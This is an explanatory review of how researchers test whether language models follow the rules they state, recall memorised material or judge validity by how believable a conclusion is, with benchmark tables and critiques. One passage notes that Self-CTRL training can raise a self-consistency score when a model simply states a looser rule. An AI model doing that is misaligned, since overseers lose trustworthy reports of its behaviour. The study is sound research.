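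The table gives raw accuracy on new inputs, with figures for the older Claude-2 as well.

| Dataset | GPT-4: direct answers | GPT-4: interpreter applies its rules | Claude-2: direct answers | Claude-2: interpreter applies its rules | Claude-2: applies its own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 64.0% | 82.5% | 51.7% | 79.2% | 75.8% |
| MiniSCAN | 61.7% | 93.3% | 23.4% | 41.2% | 4.0% |
| List Functions | 65.1% | 71.2% | 51.4% | 42.8% | 36.0% |
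| MiniARC | 33.1% | 18.7% | 24.7% | 7.2% | 3.1% |

When GPT-4 answered MiniSCAN tasks directly, it never got all ten new phrases in a task right, so its task accuracy was 0%. A model that had the correct grammar but made mistakes applying it could also score this low.

When an interpreter applied GPT-4's grammars, task accuracy was 85%, but it fell to almost zero when GPT-4 applied them itself. Task accuracy exaggerates this drop because it requires all ten phrases to be right. The scoring can't explain Claude-2's drop, however, which was from 41.2% to 4.0% in raw accuracy. The notation may have contributed, because the models wrote these grammars in a formal style meant for a program. On ACRE, where the rule is little more than a list of objects, Claude-2 lost only 3.4 points when it applied its own rules.

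On MiniARC, by contrast, GPT-4's direct answers were right more often than its written rules were, even when a program carried out the rules. This would rarely happen if GPT-4 had reached its answers by following those rules. A language model translated the rules into Python, and translation errors could explain some of the gap, but Qiu and colleagues checked the programs and found that they were often faithful to the rules. GPT-4 probably solved some of these puzzles in a way that its written rules didn't capture.

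### MIRAGE: right answers without the right rule

The list example above comes from *MIRAGE*, which tests this gap more directly. A program builds the rules from five operations on lists of digits: adding elements, copying them, swapping them, replacing them with constants, and multiplying and shifting them. It presents each rule as a list puzzle, a real-world story such as a trade, a piece of code, or a string of letters. The model sees five examples and has to state the rule in one task and answer a new case in another. The table gives accuracy on the list puzzles, first for stating the rule and then for answering the new case.

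| Model | Lists of 3 | Lists of 5 | Lists of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | 44% / 79% | 22% / 65% | 24% / 46% |
| GPT-4o | 41% / 68% | 35% / 58% | 33% / 42% |
| GPT-4 | 47% / 68% | 58% / 63% | 46% / 42% |
| Llama3-8B | 15% / 30% | 23% / 20% | 16% / 9% |

These models are no longer current. With lists of five, Claude-3.5 must have answered at least 43% of the questions correctly without stating the right rule. GPT-4 had a much smaller gap between correct answers and correct rules, and with lists of eight it stated the right rule slightly more often than it answered correctly.

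A gap of this kind doesn't prove that a model ignores its rule. A rule counts as correct only if it is right for every input, but a slightly wrong rule can still give the right answer for one input. The comparison in the table leaves out the interpreter, so it doesn't show what the wrong rules implied for the new case. The same problem affects the finding that models usually needed fewer examples to get an answer right than to state the rule.

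Better evidence comes from telling GPT-4o to write a rule and then apply it. On list puzzles, it stated the rule correctly 46% of the time with or without this instruction, but the instruction lowered its accuracy at answering from 76% to 56%. If the model had already been using the rule it would have written, the instruction should have made little difference to its answers.

*MIRAGE* attributes the correct answers to models relying on examples similar to the test input. It measures the distance between two lists as the largest difference at any one position, so [3, 3, 7] and [3, 4, 7] are 1 apart. Given five examples with lists of five numbers, GPT-4o solved 66% of list puzzles when the examples were random. Its accuracy rose to 84% when every example was within a distance of 1 from the test list, and fell to 49% when every example differed from it by more than 1 at every position. Nearby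 examples might also make the rule easier to find, so these results also fit the explanation that the model finds and applies the rule.

The results of a follow-up test are harder to reconcile with the model using a general rule. After GPT-4o had answered a case correctly, the researchers gave it five more cases governed by the same rule. When it had nearby examples to work from, it correctly answered over 90% of the cases closest to the original in one type of puzzle. Its accuracy fell steadily with distance from the original, and in another type of puzzle it was about 50% across the full range of inputs. Carelessness wouldn't produce this pattern, because lists further from the original contain the same digits and need the same sums, which most models could do almost perfectly.

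In another test, the researchers corrupted one of three examples at random. A model that relied only on the closest example should lose about a third of its correct answers, but GPT-4o lost 77% and Claude-3.5 lost 66%. The models were evidently combining several examples, although the result worked only for cases close to them.

### Stating and acting in Hero's Journey

Zheng and colleagues compared newer models' ability to state a rule with their ability to act on it in Hero's Journey, the game in which a guardian's traits determine the right weapon or the steps of the journey. Across 48 combinations of model and task, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. The models' correlation was 0.72 on tasks about choosing an item but only 0.36 on tasks about adding steps, which is too weak to rule out chance with 24 data points.

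Some models, most visibly Gemini 3.1 Flash, played the game fairly well but scored close to zero at stating the rule. People who missed the rule generally played badly. Copying items from the earlier accounts may explain some of the models' success.

These correlations are weak evidence about whether a model follows its own rule. Each data point is a model's average on a task, so a correlation will appear if some models are better at everything or some tasks are easier in every way. A tester would need to compare the stated rule with the action in each game. The human figure is imprecise because only seven people played.

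### When writing the rule first helps

If a model doesn't use a rule to reach its answers, researchers might try making it write one first. *LogiDynamics* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on analogies between words, images and symbols, then on list functions and translation from an artificial language. The models either answered directly or stated a pattern and then applied it. The table gives their average accuracy.

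| Task | Answer format | Direct answer | Pattern stated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word analogies | Multiple choice | 55.7% | 59.1% |
| Word analogies | Free text | 23.4% | 24.9% |
| Image analogies | Multiple choice | 38.9% | 53.9% |
| Symbol matrices | Multiple choice | 28.6% | 37.7% |
| Symbol matrices | Free text | 19.2% | 11.3% |
| List functions | Multiple choice | 45.0% | 52.9% |
| List functions | Free text | 43.9% | 40.9% |
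| Artificial language | Multiple choice | 41.4% | 50.5% |
| Artificial language | Free text | 29.7% | 27.1% |

Stating the pattern first always raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The gain was 11.7 points on hard analogies and 8.2 on easy ones. But stating the pattern first lowered accuracy on the three tasks that require carrying out an exact rule when the model had to write the answer itself.

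Poor execution would explain this. A model that misapplies its rule and gets [12, 12, 7] can still pick the correct answer, [11, 11, 7], from a list of options because it is the closest, but it will be wrong if it has to write the answer itself. *LogiDynamics* gives this explanation and two others: the options may help the model find the pattern, and a long written explanation may disrupt the series of examples that direct answers rely on. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) supports a role for such implicit pattern matching, reporting that when models write out their reasoning in tasks of this kind, the matching accounts for more of their successes than the written reasoning does.

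Training can make stating a rule more useful. In *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a small vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on tasks that make sense only with examples, such as working out which arithmetic operation connects the numbers in a set of pictures. Without such training, the model averaged 49.7% across eight sets of tasks when it answered directly, but only about 40% when the prompt told it to find and apply the rule.

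The researchers then trained it on worked examples of finding rules, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Its average rose to 72.3%, an improvement they credit to the explicit rules. However, the same reinforcement learning without the worked examples raised the average to 68.2%, so the worked examples added only about 4 points.

Li and colleagues also compared four models and found that those with more accurate rules gave more accurate answers. This comparison has the same weakness as the correlation in Hero's Journey, because a better model may be better at both writing rules and answering. They define "rule consistency" as whether the model's rule matches the intended one, so it doesn't show whether the answer follows from the rule the model wrote.

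### Rules written in the same reply as the answer

A model's answer seems to follow from its rule much more often when the model gives both together. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for both on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple grid puzzles. In over 90% of the cases they checked, the model's grid followed from its rule, whether or not the grid was correct. In O'Brien and colleagues' MatheMagic results, GPT-5's wrong answers also nearly always followed from the rule in its explanation.

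The rules were often not the intended ones. In one puzzle the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right colour. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. (The human figure is less certain, because about a fifth of the people's rules were missing or unclear.)

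When the puzzles were shown as images instead of text, the problem was mostly in applying the rules. With Python tools available, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, which makes the answer wrong even if the rule is right.

A model can propose a rule that matches its answer, then propose a different rule the next time it tries the same puzzle. Beger and colleagues gave models 48 puzzles three times each, as text and without tools, and classified each rule as intended, unintended but valid, or wrong. Each model's overall scores were stable, but only about 55% of its puzzles got the same classification all three times. *MIRAGE* and Hero's Journey ask for the rule and the answer separately, so the rule from one attempt would often conflict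 with the answer from another, even if the model always followed the rule it had at the time.

Newer models still solve some test grids but fail others that follow the same rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right and all ten right in 23.2% of the puzzles. If every grid had the same independent chance of success, the model would have got all ten right in only about 1% of the puzzles, so it evidently had a working rule for many of them. But in another 70% of the puzzles, it got some grids right and others wrong.

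Mondorf and colleagues describe this as a failure to apply the inferred rule consistently. It could also mean the model inferred a rule that was only partly right. A much smaller model they trained from scratch solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles after training on three examples per puzzle, and in 58.3% after training on 24. At least for that model, much of the inconsistency came from having too few examples to learn the rule.

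Agreement within a reply also doesn't prove that the rule produced the answer. A model may work out the grid first and then describe either what it did or a simpler method that gives the same grid. Developers can also train for agreement directly. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when the rule it states about its own behaviour predicts what it does. If the stated rule is to refuse a certain request but the model complies, training can make it refuse or make it state a looser rule. Either change raises the score, so a high score after such training doesn't show that the original rule was accurate.

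### Telling the explanations apart

When a model's stated rule and its answer conflict, the model may have no stable rule, may apply its rule unreliably, or may produce its answers by a process that the stated rule doesn't describe. One experiment could distinguish these explanations. The tester would ask for the rule many times, using the same examples, and run every version through an interpreter on the same new inputs. In separate conversations, the model would answer those inputs directly, several times each. Finally, the tester would give the model one of its own rules without the examples and ask it to apply the rule.

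| Explanation | Rules from repeated attempts | Model applies its written rule | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stable rule | Imply different answers | More consistent than its direct answers | Change between attempts and get worse far from the examples |
| A rule, executed unreliably | Imply the same answers | Makes about as many errors as in direct answers | Get worse when the rule needs more steps |
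| A different process from the stated rule | Imply the same answers | Agrees with the interpreter | Agree with each other but not with the rule |

Existing studies have each run part of this experiment, and they point to different explanations. On MiniSCAN, GPT-4 and Claude-2 failed even when given the grammars they had written, which suggests that they execute rules unreliably. *MIRAGE*'s distant cases suggest that GPT-4o often had a method that worked only near the examples. On MiniARC, GPT-4's direct answers were better than those from its written rules, which suggests that it used a process the rules didn't describe. These explanations can all be true of the same model on different tasks, so a single "rule-following" score would not show which of them applies.

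A tester could also check whether a written rule influences the answer that follows it. In the list example, the tester would change "second plus third" to "first plus third" in the model's text just before it answers. If the answer changes from [11, 11, 7] to [10, 10, 7], the model is using the written rule. If it doesn't change, the answer comes from somewhere else, most likely the examples.

Testing whether models follow their stated rules can't show how they answer when they don't write a rule. To study that, researchers have to look inside the network. Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B's internal states tended to be more similar for puzzles that require the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects. When they compared a puzzle with two others, one requiring the same operation and one requiring a different operation, the state for the same-operation puzzle was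 closer 73.4% of the time, against 50% by chance. But the network could contain this information without using it to answer. To test whether the network uses it, Mondorf and colleagues suggest shifting the internal state towards that of puzzles requiring another operation and checking whether the model's answers change to match.

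## Separating reasoning from recall of familiar material

A model can answer a reasoning question correctly because it saw the question and its answer during training, which makes its test score too high as a measure of reasoning. It can also miss a question it could have reasoned through because the question resembles a familiar one with a different answer, and the score is then too low.

Researchers call it "contamination" when test questions end up in a model's training text. Most benchmarks are public, and developers train on text from all over the internet, so this can happen by accident.

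Habits are harder to spot, such as the reversion errors in MatheMagic, where models gave ordinary sums although the rules had changed. Extra mathematical training may strengthen this habit. O'Brien and colleagues found that, when given eight examples of altered arithmetic, the general model Qwen2.5-7B scored 29.1% and its mathematical version scored 25.3%. That difference is small, but only the general model improved when they added more examples.

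Testers have several remedies, and each leaves something open.

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual task (a familiar task with a changed rule) | The remembered answer is usually wrong | The task may be harder, and old habits interfere |
| Invented words | Knowledge of the things named | The form of the argument may be familiar |
| Freshly generated items | The exact question and its answer | Remembered methods still work, and new numbers may be harder |
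| Enciphered text | The identity of the language | Leftover letters can reveal it, and the text is harder to process |
| Altered copy of a known puzzle | The remembered answer is wrong for the copy | A failure may be an ordinary mistake |

None of these stops a model from using a method it remembers, and none should, because someone who learned long division at school is still reasoning when they divide two new numbers. The relevant measure is how well the model can still apply the method when the details change.

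### Eleven familiar tasks with changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built the counterfactual tasks that Cheng and colleagues later borrowed. They paired 11 ordinary tasks with altered versions meant to require the same procedure. Addition uses base 8, 9, 11 or 16 instead of base 10. Python becomes "ThonPy", which differs only in numbering list items from 1 instead of 0. Chess games start with the knights and bishops swapped, and guitars have one or two strings tuned differently.

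A model that misread the changed rule would fail the altered task even if it could have done the reasoning. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question that also depends on the rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. The number after 18 is 20, because base 9 has no digit 9. For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2, all now superseded. They did substantially worse on the altered tasks, and their accuracy in arithmetic sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding the tasks can't explain most of its drop in performance. In another task, the models wrote code to draw objects. The share of GPT-3.5's programs with valid syntax fell from 99% for upright objects to 62% for upside-down ones, although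 the syntax rules were the same for both.

The best evidence that familiarity mattered comes from comparing the altered versions with each other. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. Base 16 needs six extra digits, so its results should have been among the worst if only difficulty mattered. GPT-4 also did best with the altered guitar tuning that guitarists use most.

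Wu and colleagues also lengthened the numbers being added from two digits to four, and GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases. They attribute this to memorised sums, but a well-practised method for base 10 seems a better explanation, because there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and a model can hardly have memorised the answers to most of them.

Most scores on the altered tasks were still above chance, and models that did well on an ordinary task tended to do well on its altered version. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

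### New numbers in old word problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K word problems into templates and made 50 versions of each by filling in new names and numbers, without changing the arithmetic rules needed to solve them. They also made a set called NoOp, in which each question contains an extra clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

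| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on the original questions and on new versions of them. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range of scores on the new versions. They suggested contamination as one explanation, and also hypothesised that language models can't do genuine logical reasoning.

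The drop in scores when names and numbers are changed doesn't support a conclusion that strong. With only 100 original questions, a score of 87% has a margin of error of about 7 points. The agreement among 21 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than their variants, nearly every model would show a drop.

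*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that treats all versions of a question as related. Only eight showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid this. Accounting for the larger numbers removed the effect in four of the eight models. In five of the eight, the effect disappeared under each of four other prompts, two of which had the model write Python instead of doing the arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results would not be significant under an earlier critique's assumptions. However, 100 questions are too few to rule out a small contamination effect.

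Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the effect of irrelevant clauses, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1%, a drop far too large to be chance. The names and numbers were new in both sets, so the model can't have been recalling answers. A remembered habit of using every number can explain the drop, since school problems rarely mention a number that the solution doesn't use. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause didn't generally help.

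Some of these questions would mislead a person too. One gives the prices of 10 loaves and 10 muffins and asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer ignores the donation, but a reader might reasonably assume that the condition matters.

Later models handle many such changes well. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, expanded the same 100 questions into 4,473 tests with rewordings, typing errors, odd formatting and irrelevant material, each at increasing severity. The stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly withstood surface changes to the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant context, but GPT-4o-mini did not. These tests measure resistance to distraction much better than they detect recall, because they keep the original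 numbers and answers, and a model that had memorised the 100 answers could also pass them.

All four models Golsefid tested did badly on questions with an impossible premise. They calculated an answer instead of pointing out the problem, although they reliably detected when essential information was missing. Calculating an answer anyway again looks like a habit from school problems, which almost always have one. Every model's performance also collapsed at some level of conflicting instructions, but this is harder to interpret because a model that obeys a line telling it to disregard the question may be following instructions too readily rather than reasoning badly.

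### Memorised knights and knaves

Researchers using public benchmarks have to guess what a model saw in training. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, avoided this by training models on a known set of puzzles and then changing the puzzles slightly. In each puzzle, everyone is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies.

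Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knaves. Ben can't be a knight, because his statement would then be false. He is therefore a knave, and Ann is a knight. Now suppose Ben instead says that at least one of them is a knave. If Ben were a knave, this would be true, but knaves don't tell the truth. Ben must therefore be the knight and Ann the knave. Someone who gave the memorised answer to the original puzzle would get both identities wrong.

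Xie and colleagues calculate a memorisation score:

memorisation score = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after the change) ÷ all puzzles

Ordinary unreliability also raises this memorisation score. A model that memorised nothing but solved a random half of all puzzles would score 25%, so it is more useful to compare scores on training puzzles with scores on new ones. After training, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini generally scored higher on the puzzles they had trained on than on new ones, reaching about 50% for puzzles with eight people.

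Changing a statement lowered accuracy more than changing names or the order of the statements. Redefining the words so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth lowered it the most, to nearly zero, although the logic stayed the same. The models probably kept using the usual meaning of "knight" out of habit rather than because they had memorised a solution.

The same training also made the models better at reasoning. Models trained on puzzles and answers without worked steps improved on new puzzles, including puzzles with more or fewer people than those in training. Llama3-8B memorised more puzzles as training continued, but of the puzzles it solved, it could also solve a growing share after they were changed. Memorising some puzzles therefore doesn't show that a model can't solve others.

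Without special training, the best ordinary models of 2024 solved at most 70% of the two-person puzzles and 11% of the eight-person ones. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles and 67% of the eighteen-person ones.

Interpreting a gap in accuracy between familiar and altered items requires knowing the accuracy on the familiar items. *A2RBench* (2026) measures reliance on familiar symbols as the drop in accuracy after a puzzle's symbols are remapped. On its 108 seed tasks, GPT-5 scored 38.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 23.2%. A model that solves so few puzzles in their original form has little accuracy to lose, so a small drop would be weak evidence about how it reasons. GPT-5.4 also used less than a third as many tokens as GPT-5, which suggests that it scored lower because it reasoned for less time.

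### Is the altered task simply harder?

The main objection to counterfactual tasks, which Wu and colleagues raise themselves, is that they may be harder for anyone. Base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of. A musician naming the seventh note of a melody in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then shift it, which adds a step. The unfamiliar version also requires the solver to suppress a habit. Any of these could lower accuracy, so a drop doesn't prove that a model is reciting familiar material. Wu and colleagues believed that people would manage the altered tasks if they had enough time, but they didn't test any people.

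Psychologists and computer scientists have long argued over whether language models solve letter puzzles by reasoning or by recalling familiar material. In one such puzzle, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and most people say that "i j k l" should change to "i j k m". In 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most puzzles of this type, and concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) repeated the test with a shuffled alphabet and larger steps between letters. GPT-3's accuracy fell sharply on most kinds of puzzle, while people's stayed high.

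Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count, which language models were known to do badly. They argued that a model has to convert letters to positions to find the letter that follows "t" in an unfamiliar order. When they let GPT-4 run code, which it used to look up the positions, its accuracy rose to about the human level.

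This is good evidence that GPT-4 could work out the analogies with help, but help with counting was not the only difference between the two conditions. GPT-4 was prompted to give only the answer when it couldn't use code, but was free to write out its reasoning when it could use code, and usually did. Some of the improvement may have come from that. Results on ten puzzles that extended a sequence in steps of two do favour the counting explanation, because GPT-4 used code to measure the step in only one of them, and that was the only one it got right.

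Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rejected the premise that these puzzles require counting. The simplest ones can be solved just by knowing which letter comes next in the alphabet printed in the prompt. GPT-4 could name the next letter every time and the previous one at least 97% of the time. Yet across ordinary, shuffled and symbol alphabets, it solved only 45.2% of the simplest puzzles, while people solved 75.4%.

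They also changed a second kind of puzzle, a three-by-three grid of digits with one cell missing.

| Solver | Original grids | Missing cell moved | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |

The missing cell in these puzzles is normally at the bottom right, and GPT-4 scored 33 points lower when it was moved. General difficulty doesn't explain the drop, because people did no worse, and neither does bad counting, because the puzzles involve no counting. GPT-4 could also say correctly where the gap was. However, the choice of symbols made little difference, which would be surprising if the model were reciting familiar strings of digits. GPT-4 seems to have relied on the layout. When the gap is at the end, the model can solve the puzzle by continuing the text, which is what it was trained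 to do.

Lewis and Mitchell make the stronger argument about counting, but Webb and colleagues are right that a model can fail an altered task for reasons other than a weakness in the reasoning being tested. Human scores are a useful but incomplete control for this, because a change that makes a task no harder for people may still make it harder for a system that produces text from left to right. All of these models are now out of date, and Lewis and Mitchell had them answer without writing out any reasoning.

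### Inferring the grammar of an unnamed language

*Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (Zhang, Aycock and Miyao, 2026) applies a cipher to a purely inductive task. The model is given sentences in an unnamed language with their English translations, and has to identify one feature of the grammar, such as whether numerals come before or after nouns. The answers come from Grambank, a database compiled by linguists, and the test uses 195 of its 2,467 languages.

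Models can often identify a language even when its name is left out. From 16 sentence pairs, Qwen3.6-27B could name 59% of the languages, Gemma 4 31B 66%, and GPT-5.6 Luna 80%. A model that recognises Estonian can answer from what it already knows about Estonian instead of working it out from the pairs. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the translations so that they no longer matched the sentences, the open models' accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points with up to 128 pairs. The models still quoted the sentences as evidence. Gemma 4, for example, explained the English word "issues" with words from an unrelated line about recipe ingredients.

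Zhang and colleagues therefore enciphered the 127 languages in Latin script that their method could handle. Simply swapping letters within a language's own alphabet can still reveal the language. An enciphered Polish text still contains the accented letters of Polish, and 87% of the languages have a set of special characters that no other language in the test shares. With that cipher, Qwen3.6 identified between three and nine languages per run and cited the accents as its reason. The improved cipher replaces the basic letter and the accent separately, using a pool shared by all the languages. If "a" becomes "e", then "á" might become "è". After this change, the two open models identified almost none of the languages, and GPT-5.6 Luna identified 3% to 4%, all of them well-known European ones.

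Zhang and colleagues tested translations in English and 14 other known languages. Across all 15, adding the translations raised Gemma 4's chance of giving the known language's value for a feature by 20 points, but didn't raise its chance of giving the right one. For example, Japanese puts the verb at the end of the sentence. With Japanese translations, Gemma 4 said that 74% of the languages that don't do this were verb-final, compared with 15% when it had no translations. With English alone, the results had looked like induction because accuracy rose with more sentence pairs and fell when the translations were shuffled. With 128 pairs, shuffling lowered accuracy by 5.3 points for Gemma 4 and 6.1 for Qwen3.6. English had seemed to help mainly because it happens to share the right answer on 62% of the questions.

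The cipher lowered accuracy by about 8 points even on languages that none of the models could identify in their original form, compared with about 15 points on the others. Roughly half of the 15-point drop therefore has a cause other than lost recognition. Enciphered text may be harder to process, or the original words may have hinted at a language's family or region.

### When the common answer is a good guess

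Zhang and colleagues also tested the open models, without a cipher, on the 24 languages that no model could identify. They used every feature Grambank records for those languages. Always answering with each feature's most common value worldwide would score 74.8%. Both models came close to that score but never exceeded it.

Choosing the common pattern can be sound induction. In this test, 157 of 194 languages put the subject before the verb in sentences like "the dog sleeps", so the odds favour that order by about 4 to 1 before anyone reads a sentence. Suppose a few hard-to-read sentences triple the odds of a different answer. By Bayes' theorem, the common order still has a probability of about 59%, so it remains the better guess. Someone who always reasoned like this would be right more often than not, but would get nearly every unusual language wrong when the evidence was weak.

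Evidence should overcome such a default, but here it didn't. On the 952 questions where the common value is wrong, Gemma 4 scored 41.0% when given only the language's name and 36.7% when given 16 sentence pairs instead. Qwen3.6 scored 46.6% and 35.5%, and more pairs didn't bring either model clearly above its starting point. The comparison shows that the sentences were a poor substitute for the name. Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the sentences lowered accuracy, but the models given sentences no longer had the name, which can prompt recall of facts about a language that its text does not.

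Copying the known language's grammar can't be defended in this way. A sensible default would be the same whether the translations were in English or Japanese, because the language of the translations is not evidence about the language being studied.

Some of the features may also never appear in the sentences a model receives, and then the common answer is the best one available. Zhang and colleagues plan to have linguists mark which features each sample gives evidence for. That would distinguish a model that gives the common answer only when the sentences lack evidence from one that gives it even when they clearly show a different answer.

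## Separating logical validity from believable content

A model's knowledge of the world can also interfere with its judgment of a new argument. If the conclusion is true, the model may label the argument valid without checking whether the conclusion follows from the premises. This is a content effect, a shift in validity judgments caused by how believable the conclusion is.

### Four cells

To measure the effect, testers cross valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions.

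| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All songbirds are birds. All sparrows are songbirds. So all sparrows are birds. | All songbirds are fish. All sparrows are songbirds. So all sparrows are fish. |
| Invalid | All birds are animals. All sparrows are animals. So all sparrows are birds. | All fish are animals. All sparrows are animals. So all sparrows are fish. |

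Both arguments in a row have the same form, so a model that relies only on form will treat them alike. Both arguments in a column have the same conclusion, so a model that relies only on whether the conclusion is true will classify the top left and bottom right arguments correctly and the other two incorrectly.

The design can't balance the truth of the premises across all conditions. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, because true premises would make the conclusion true, but an invalid argument can reach a false conclusion from true premises, as the one about fish and animals does. So a model that rejects arguments because their premises are false will also score lower on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

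Suppose a model has the following accuracy in the four cells (the numbers are made up).

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 95% | 75% |
| Invalid | 65% | 85% |

content effect = ½ × [(95 − 75) + (85 − 65)] = 20 points

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) uses this formula. The model accepts 95% of valid arguments when the conclusion is believable and 75% when it isn't. For invalid arguments, the figures are 35% and 15%, so a believable conclusion raises the acceptance rate by 20 points in both cases. The model's overall accuracy is 80%, the same as that of a model with no content effect that scored 80% on each of the four combinations of validity and believability. A model that accepted arguments only when the conclusion was believable, regardless of validity, would have a content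 effect of 100 points.

### Asking two questions about one argument

People show content effects too. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. They also rejected some valid ones with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of arguing that some students write essays because all students read and some people who read also write essays. This argument is invalid because the essay writers might all be non-students. People often accept it, but they are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes "some students are professors".

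Psychologists have also asked people about the same set of arguments in two ways, either whether each argument is valid or whether it is strong. According to *How types of premises modulate the typicality effect in category-based induction*, logical validity had more influence on the answers about validity, while similarity between the premise and the conclusion had more influence on the answers about strength. For instance, "Crows have this enzyme, so ravens have it" is invalid, but the similarity of the two birds makes it fairly strong.

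This second design is directly relevant to the difference between deduction and induction because the argument's words, subject and length stay the same and only the standard changes, from whether the conclusion must be true to whether the premises make it likely.

The design also addresses whether deduction and induction are just two kinds of problem or involve different mental processes, which *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* describes as an open question. People might judge how good an argument is on a single scale, and set a higher threshold for calling it "valid" than for calling it "strong". *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* describes a similar single-scale theory of how people recognise things they have seen before. On a single scale, changing the question can't reverse the order of two arguments. If people called argument A valid more often than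 argument B, but called B strong more often than A, they would have to be using more than one scale.

Nobody seems to have published this matched test for language models. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) covers the strength question. In that study, people assumed that the stated facts were true and chose which of two arguments was stronger. Bertolazzi and colleagues asked models whether an argument was valid and, separately, whether its conclusion was true. The second question doesn't measure strength, because a model can answer it without looking at the argument. For example, "All sparrows are birds" is true whatever the premises are. The missing test would be easy to run by giving the model each argument in two separate chats, one asking about validity and the other about strength.

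### Content effects in early models

Lampinen and colleagues tested people and several older models, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, on new problems of three types. In the easiest type, they had to complete a statement such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". People and models nearly always made the logical choice, and content had no significant effect on accuracy.

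Syllogisms were harder, and both the people and every model did better on them when the content supported the right answer. Like the people, the models erred mainly by accepting arguments because their conclusions were believable. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the judgments of people and three of the models depended more on whether it followed from the premises.

The third type was the Wason selection task, a puzzle from the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The solver must turn over the cards that could break the rule, which are D and 7. Most people pick D, but many then pick 3 instead of 7. They do much better when the rule is that people who drink alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Realistic rules also helped the models, though the advantage fell just short of statistical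 significance for two of them. The large models generally did better than people on this task and made different mistakes.

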